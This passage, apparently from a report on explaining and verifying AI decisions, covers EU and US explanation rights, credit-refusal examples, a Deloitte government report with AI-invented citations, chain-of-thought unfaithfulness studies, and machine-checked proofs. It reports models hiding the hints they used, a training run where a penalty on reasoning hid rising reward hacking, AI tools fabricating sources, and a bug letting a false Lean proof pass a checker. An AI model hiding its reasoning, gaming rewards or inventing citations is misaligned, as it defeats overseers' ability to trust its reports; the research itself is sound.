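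Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge can therefore compare the explanation with the real formula even if the customer never sees it.

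The judgment did not make the expert's list a minimum requirement. With the formula and other people's scores, a specialist could recalculate CK's score and check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone. A short, plain-language explanation is more useful to most customers, but nobody can use it to make that check.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act creates further duties for the companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers).

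| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks, and how to interpret its output |
| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | The people who oversee it | The means to understand its limits, notice faults, and override or stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

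Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to inform the organisation that decides whether to rely on the system. But a bank could receive the required accuracy figures without learning which inputs raise or lower a score, because providers only have to describe a system's ability to explain its output "where applicable".

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, and an outside body has to assess the product's safety. It also classes a system as high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions about welfare benefits. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

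The list in Annex III is a rough guide to how much harm an error would do. It includes credit scoring whether a mistake would lose someone a phone contract or a home, whereas the FDA's draft would have companies rate each use of a model separately. Article 86 covers only systems on the list, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI skin-cancer test, which is a medical device, would usually have no right to an explanation under it. Yet a missed melanoma is much worse than a refused phone contract. CK might also have no right under Article 86 if the agency used a formula that people had written by hand, since the Act does not count that as AI.

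*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

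The amendments do not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. But they do postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will matter most when a person makes the final decision with help from AI, because the GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions.

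### Reasons for applicants and checks for lenders

An explanation owed to a person should help them understand and contest a decision, whereas a check required because errors have serious consequences should help someone decide whether to rely on the model at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw a similar line between contesting a decision and justifying the use of a model. Justification concerns everyone the model might affect, and developers and institutions have to provide the evidence, which experts usually have to evaluate. A person contesting a decision has to find the error themselves, normally without expertise and against an organisation that may not want it found.

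American credit law separates the two quite clearly. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons. The detailed rules suggest that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One acceptable method is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Congress wanted to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes, and to discourage lenders from discriminating.

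The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance dealt with banks' own reliance on models. It recommended that independent teams, with enough influence to force changes, examine a model's assumptions, data and robustness. It also advised banks to use several tests, because one is rarely enough. An applicant would not see this work, and a list of four reasons would be of little use to the teams doing it.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying that a model was too complex to explain. It added that explanations based on an approximate copy of the model might not be accurate enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew its guidance on complex models in May 2025, although the legal duty to give reasons remains.

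### A correct explanation of a wrong refusal

Huang and Grote describe a woman called Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. Some invented numbers show how an accurate explanation could leave the mistake undetected.

Suppose the bank loses €9,000 on a customer who defaults and earns €1,000 from one who repays. By the threshold formula, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10 per cent. Aisha earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 towards her debts, or 30 per cent of her income. The bank's records still include a car loan that she has paid off, which adds €450 a month and raises the figure to 45 per cent. The model gives her a 14 per cent risk of default, and the bank refuses her. With the correct figure, the model would have given her 6 per cent.

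The bank could tell her several things, all of them true:

| What the bank provides | What Aisha can notice |
|---|---|
| "With €600 more income a month, you would have been approved" | Nothing wrong |
| "With debt payments of at most 37.5 per cent of your income, you would have been approved" | Her payments are already below that, so there must be a mistake |
| The debts on her file | The bank has included the old car loan |

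The first explanation is faithful to the model, easy to understand and of the kind the Court of Justice suggested. But it would mislead Aisha about what to do, because she might spend a year trying to earn more when she only needed to correct a record. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask applicants to confirm their data, which is cheaper and more reliable than trying to generate the right counterfactual.

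Suppose instead that Aisha does pay 45 per cent of her income towards debts, but the model overestimates the risk for people who have recently moved to the country because the training data included so few of them. Their real risk at this level of debt is 5 per cent, and the model estimates it at 14 per cent. Aisha could not discover the fault by studying her own case, because her file is correct and every explanation in the table would be accurate.

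The bank would not discover it from its ordinary records either, because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to 200 of them chosen at random. If the model is right, about 28 will default and the bank will lose about €80,000. If the real risk is 5 per cent, about 10 will default and the bank will earn about €100,000. This test would show whether the bank should rely on the model for recent arrivals, but it would not have corrected the entry for the car loan.

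### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanation tools cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong. They start from the inductive risk that a bank accepts when it sets a threshold for refusing loans. They call a refusal "epistemically correct" if the applicant's true risk, given her true data, exceeds that threshold. The bank's actual decision can differ from the correct one because of errors in the model or the data.

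Applicants can check an explanation against common sense. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the bank would have accepted someone almost identical to Aisha. If two such similar people should be treated alike, the bank is wrong about one of them, but that may be the other person rather than Aisha. LIME, the tool that fits a simple formula around one case, provides even weaker evidence. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants are probably wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these claims and conclude that such tools reveal only an error "somewhere" near the applicant. Since most models make errors somewhere, finding one this way is a poor reason to reverse a decision.

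They propose three better kinds of evidence. One is that the data was incorrect, as with the car loan. To show this, applicants need to see their data and run the model on a limited number of corrected inputs. This is the strongest proposal, because a bank that trusts its model has little reason to object to running it on correct data.

Another is disagreement between equally accurate models. Developers' arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting values, can produce models that have the same overall accuracy but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 40 of them would approve Aisha. If approval is the right decision, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 40 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of getting her case wrong.

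This shows that the decision was partly a matter of luck, which is a good reason for a person to review it. It does not show that the refusal was wrong, since the 60 models that refused her may be right. Agreement between models does not show that a decision is right either. All 100 would refuse Aisha if they used the same wrong figure for her debts, just as different kinds of model all learned from the pneumonia records that asthma lowers the risk of death.

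Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to submit evidence that the model didn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better job. They argue that perfect models would make no more wrong decisions with extra evidence than without it. That is true if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not always when one error is worse than the other. Suppose 100 applicants each appear to have a 9 per cent risk of default. The bank lends to all of them, and 9 default, costing it €81,000. If extra evidence had shown that 50 of them had an 18 per cent risk and the other 50 had none, the bank would have refused the first 50, of whom 41 would have repaid. Wrong decisions would have risen from 9 to 41, but their cost would have fallen to €41,000 in lost profit. More evidence lets the bank follow its own priorities more closely, which is not always good for applicants.

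Huang and Grote require less from an explanation, which they think only has to reveal a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not to overturn the decision. By that standard, an error somewhere nearby might sometimes be enough. An explanation can also be enough on its own to support a complaint of discrimination. If a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, all else equal, she has a strong complaint even if the model is very accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such moral objections aside.

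Finding the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination is difficult. A model might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of protected characteristics. With one alternative for each characteristic, two characteristics require 3 tests and ten require 1,023. The company can also choose to report only harmless counterfactuals, such as the benefit of another year's experience.

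Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit would make it harder to reconstruct the model or extract other people's private data. They admit that the proposal is expensive and that the answers could help people game the system. The expense seems justified for mortgages, but probably not for ten-euro phone contracts.

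Like Babic and colleagues, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) favours justifiable AI over explainable AI. It also uses credit scoring as its example. But a good reason to refuse credit to people who spend 45 per cent of their income on debts would not reveal that Aisha spends only 30 per cent.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to the evidence they propose. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* clearly supports this for personal data, which people may check for accuracy. The GDPR also lets people express their point of view about an automated decision, which could include submitting new evidence. The case for a right to question the model is weaker. The Court of Justice said that companies could tell people how different data would have changed the result, but it did not say that people may choose which changes to test.

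### What the public wants

Laws that require explanations for important decisions partly match public opinion. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI systems that made the decision and those that only advised a person.

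The researchers repeated the study with representative samples of 258 people in the United States and 246 in Britain. In both countries, people rated explanations about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. They also cared more about explanations when the AI was distributing something scarce.

High-stakes uses differ from low-stakes ones in many other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 84 people versions of the same five situations, such as an AI system allocating vaccines, that differed only in stakes and scarcity. Higher stakes and greater scarcity each independently made people consider an explanation more important.

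But when people had to choose between explanation and accuracy, they preferred accuracy, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which they most wanted explanations.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports a more mixed result from two earlier citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as highly. They were few, but they had much longer to think than survey respondents. Their votes fit Sullivan's contrast between a patient, who mainly wants the right treatment, and a prisoner, who is also owed a reason that concerns him personally.

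The preference for accuracy need not count against demanding more transparency when errors would do serious harm. Nussberger and colleagues asked about explanations in non-technical terms, the kind owed to the person affected. Someone who gives up such an explanation for a more accurate system still depends on others to establish that it is accurate for people like them. Aisha's bank could report excellent accuracy for the customers it had accepted while being badly wrong about recent arrivals it had turned away.

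## Language models in research and policy advice: citations, written reasoning and checked proofs

When a bank's model estimates Aisha's risk of default, someone else has to supply the reasons. A language model, a program that produces text, can give reasons with its answer. It may cite sources, set out the steps of its reasoning, or give a proof that another program can check. A reader can examine all of these without looking inside the model, but some are much stronger evidence than others that the answer is right.

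### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The review was to check whether the software followed the law and the department's policies. People could unlawfully lose their income if the review wrongly approved the system, and the government might pay for unnecessary repairs if the review wrongly found fault.

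Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. He told Above the Law that either an AI had made it up or it was "the world's best kept secret". He went on to catalogue about 20 errors, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported the story in August. Emails that DEWR (2025) later released include the newspaper's questions, which list these errors among others:

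| What the report cited | What was wrong | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two books by Crawford | Neither exists | Search a library catalogue |
| An article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist | Look up the journal issue |
| An article by Terry Carney, in support of a point about software design | The title was wrong, and the article is about the conditions attached to welfare | Read the article |
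| A statement by "Justice Davis" in a case about welfare debts | Justice Davies's orders do not contain it | Read the orders |
| The reference number of that case | It belongs to an unrelated migration case | Look up the number |

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. DEWR had agreed that the firm could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. But at the end of the review, Deloitte's staff gave AI tools their source list and draft citations and asked for complete citations in the right style. They also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case. They checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

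The department had also checked the formatting of the footnotes before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers, but did not identify any invented works. A check for broken links does not detect an invented book cited without a link.

An explanation tool would have been of little use here. It might have shown which words in the prompt influenced the invented title, but someone still needed to check the sources, which they could have done by searching a library catalogue without any access to the model.

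### What the firm and the department did

In September Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them. She asked the firm to return the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* puts the contract at A$440,000, so the firm returned about 22 per cent of it.

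Deloitte issued a corrected report on 26 September. The new version disclosed the use of generative AI (Fortune, 2025), but Deloitte's letter about the changes mentions only the code-analysis tool that DEWR had approved, not the tools that had produced the false citations. In October the firm's chief executive apologised and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

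Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, and PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes him saying that "you cannot trust the recommendations" when the report rests on a flawed method that the firm did not originally disclose.

Deloitte may well be right that it would have made the same recommendations without the false references. If so, the references were not among its reasons, and readers who took them as support overestimated how much support there was. The recommendations must then have rested mainly on interviews, documents and the analysis of the code, most of which outsiders cannot see.

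Rudge's conclusion goes further than the evidence. The false citations came from a different task, so they do not show that the code analysis was wrong. But they are indirect evidence against it, because Deloitte relied on staff review to catch errors in both tasks, and staff had missed a citation to a nonexistent book, which is easier to catch than an error in the code analysis.

### How many citations to check

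GPTZero, a company that sells software for checking citations, found problems with more than 30 of the report's 141 citations and judged 19 of the citations, about 13 per cent of the total, to be invented. The rate is weak evidence about AI research tools at the end of 2026, because Deloitte's own platform ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

Even a much lower rate would be a problem in a long report. If each citation a tool produces has an independent 1 per cent chance of being invented, a report with 141 citations has about a 76 per cent chance of containing at least one invented citation.

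Sampling is a quick way to find out whether a report has a serious problem. If 19 of 141 citations are false, checking 20 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a sample cannot show that the remaining citations are accurate, so it is a better basis for rejecting a report than for relying on it. Checking all 141 at ten minutes each would take about 24 hours, which is not much for a contract of this size.

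After the newspaper asked questions, someone checked the citations one by one. The resulting spreadsheet, which DEWR (2025) released, marks each entry as "Accurate" or "Review required". The notes mostly concern whether a work exists and whether its authors, title and date are right. For example, one entry had mixed up the names of two accounting researchers, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles. The spreadsheet also marks some interview records as accurate, but outsiders cannot check them because they are not public.

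A citation can pass this kind of check and still not support the sentence it follows. Carney's article is not about software design, so correcting its title would not have made it support a claim on that subject. Someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim to catch that error, which takes longer than ten minutes and sometimes requires an expert. If checkers have limited time, they should spend it on the citations behind the recommendations that would do most harm if they were wrong.

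### Why written reasoning may not be the real reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its conclusion, even though it looks like a record of that process. Similarly, some saliency maps for image classifiers hardly depended on what the network had learned.

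A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning steps it writes can influence its answer. But for each piece, the model also performs a huge number of calculations that never appear in the text. A cue in the question may make these calculations favour a particular answer from the start, and the written steps may then lead to that answer without mentioning the cue. Models learn from text in which people justify their conclusions, so they are good at producing plausible justifications. Later training often rewards them for correct answers, even if the written steps had nothing to do with those answers.

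Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the steps. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the result as showing that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it did not need that half. This method tests input sensitivity, using the model's own text as the input.

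Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a different test in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints attributed answer A to a Stanford professor. Others hid the answer in data attached to the question, or in what looked like code for grading it. The researchers then picked out the cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. The hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning would have mentioned it.

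Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The experiment is convincing because the researchers knew what had changed each answer, which users almost never know. But both models are now old, and the hints were artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same fault on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints. One sign of the fault is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes faithfulness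 as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single measurement does not apply everywhere.

The more often a model mentions the cues it uses, the more a reader learns when its reasoning mentions none. Suppose a model relies on an improper cue in 20 out of 100 answers and mentions it in 5 of them. Of the other 95 answers, 15 also depended on the cue, which is about 16 per cent. A reader who finds nothing wrong in the reasoning should therefore lower the estimated risk only from 20 to 16 per cent.

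### A penalty that made the reasoning less informative

Training can make written reasoning even less informative. In October 2026 Google released a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

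Google researchers examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

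If hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and might have concluded that the penalty was working. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from a single small run.

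A reader cannot tell from a chain of thought whether the model that wrote it was trained this way. An organisation that wants to use written reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised during training. The FDA's draft guidance would ask drug companies for similar information.

### Reasoning as an argument

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Suppose a model writes that a welfare payment was unlawful because the law requires ten days' notice and the recipient got six. An official can check the law and the date on the letter. If both claims are correct and no exception applies, the conclusion follows, even if the model reached it because the question sounded like a complaint.

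Here the official treats the text as an argument, and an argument can be good whatever produced it. Babic and colleagues distinguish between normative and motivating reasons, and the official needs only the normative ones to judge the argument. But those reasons must be complete, and nothing in the text guarantees that they are. If the law has an exception for emergencies and the text omits it, every step the official checks will be correct and the conclusion may still be wrong.

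Judgments that weigh many considerations are harder to check in this way. If a model recommends one of two job applicants after discussing their experience, references and interviews, its remarks may all be true and yet could have supported the other applicant just as well. A name or an address could have decided the recommendation. The reader then needs to know the motivating reasons, and the chain of thought is poor evidence of those. A better test would be to change the name, run the model again several times and compare the recommendations.

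Gaps in long arguments are easy to miss. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler, because a model, unlike a human colleague, has no reputation to lose. A proof checker rejects any proof with a gap.

### A counterexample that nobody has to take on trust

In December 2026 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper was five pages long and had passed a machine check. An internal Claude model had found the argument.

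The problem concerns rules that move the points of a space. If you rotate ordinary space about a vertical axis, most points move, but every point on the axis stays on it. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the rule never takes you out of. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has one. A bounded linear operator is a rule that respects addition and scaling and never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor. In a Hilbert space, lengths and angles are defined. The subspace also has to be closed, which means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and it can't be just the zero point or the whole space.

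In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, but only on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper concluding that every operator on a Hilbert space has such a subspace. Claude's paper proves the opposite by constructing an operator that has none. Enflo's track record gave readers in 2023 good reason to believe him, because he had already solved the problem for Banach spaces.

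### What a proof checker verifies

The proof has an ordinary mathematical version and a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a fully precise form. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems by a fixed set of rules. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the whole proof, even if the step is plausible.

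Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of the result. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and traced all 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items it depends on. They found no placeholders for missing steps and only Lean's three standard axioms. Three separately written checkers accepted the proof. As a control, the auditors set one checker to disallow one of the axioms, and it correctly rejected the proof.

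That leaves people with two main things to check. One is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, because a kernel will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. If the Lean statement had been about Banach spaces, for example, the proof would only have repeated Enflo and Read's work from the 1980s. The auditors therefore expanded each definition in the statement until they could confirm that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces, bounded linear operators and closed subspaces.

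Removing the single word "closed" from the statement changes the answer to the problem. If you apply the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point, all the finite combinations of the results form an invariant subspace that never fills the whole space. So if subspaces did not have to be closed, every operator would have one. The auditors proved this in Lean. They also deleted the word from the formal statement and confirmed that Claude's proof no longer worked.

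The proof checker itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed one in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, which let the security firm write a short, invalid proof that Lean marked as correct. The invariant subspace proof uses version 4.34.1, released after the fix, and the separate checkers give further protection because a programming mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others. They would not help if the logic they all implement were inconsistent, but that would also cast doubt on much other mathematics.

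### Why nobody needs to know how the model found it

A proof that passes these checks is equally good whether the model found it by insight or by a lucky guess. The theorem is no weaker even if the model's account of how it found the proof is completely unfaithful. Accepting a checked proof is different from trusting a pneumonia model for its good record, because the checker examines the result that people want to rely on, while a record of accurate predictions does not rule out a mistake about the next patient.

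The method also works for proofs that no person could read. Anthropic (2026) reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long. The theorem itself is a single sentence: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Anthropic also reports that another program confirmed that the formal statement was the same as the one already in Lean's public mathematics library. People can therefore concentrate on a few lines and leave the rest to the checkers.

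Rudner's point that no evidence is ever complete still applies, since the statement or the checkers could contain a mistake that everyone has missed. But the remaining risk is in the statement and the checkers, which anyone can inspect, and not inside the language model. If an error would do more harm, the right response would be to have more people read the statement and to run more checkers, because interpreting the network would add almost nothing.

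Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. To understand why, they need a readable proof, and Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough of Claude's construction. They gain this understanding by studying the proof, so they do not need insight into the model either.

### Why most policy claims cannot have such a proof

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. In mathematics the premises are agreed axioms and definitions, but in policy they include claims about the world, which a proof checker cannot verify. Suppose a conclusion follows from five premises, each 95 per cent certain. Checking every step by machine removes the risk of a faulty step, but the conclusion is still only guaranteed to be at least 75 per cent certain, because the premises' five chances of error can add up to 25 per cent.

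The system that Deloitte reviewed would be an unusually good candidate for formal checking, because much of it is computer code. These invented examples show how far a proof could go:

| Claim | What a proof could establish | What people would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The software never stops a payment without first recording a warning | The whole claim, if the formal model of the software is accurate | Whether this is what the law requires, and whether the warning reached the person |
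| This person had no reasonable excuse for missing an appointment | Almost nothing | What happened, and what counts as reasonable |
| Penalties help people find work | That the researchers' calculations are correct | Whether the data are sound and the comparison is fair |
| The penalties are fair | What follows from a given definition of fairness | Which definition to use |

For the first claim, as with the invariant subspace problem, the hard part is the formal statement. It is harder here because mathematicians had agreed for decades on what a closed subspace is, while a phrase such as "reasonable excuse" is deliberately open so that officials and courts can apply it to situations legislators did not foresee. Anyone who replaced it with a precise rule would be making new policy, and the people affected might reject the rule however carefully a machine had checked its consequences.

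Officials would therefore have to support most of the last column with evidence, which a language model can provide only by citing it. A proof can still narrow a dispute about policy. The formula that connects the error rates of a tool like COMPAS is a theorem, and a proof checker could verify it in moments. A legislature that accepts the theorem can stop asking developers for a tool that treats groups with different base rates equally by every measure, but it still has to decide which measure should differ between groups.
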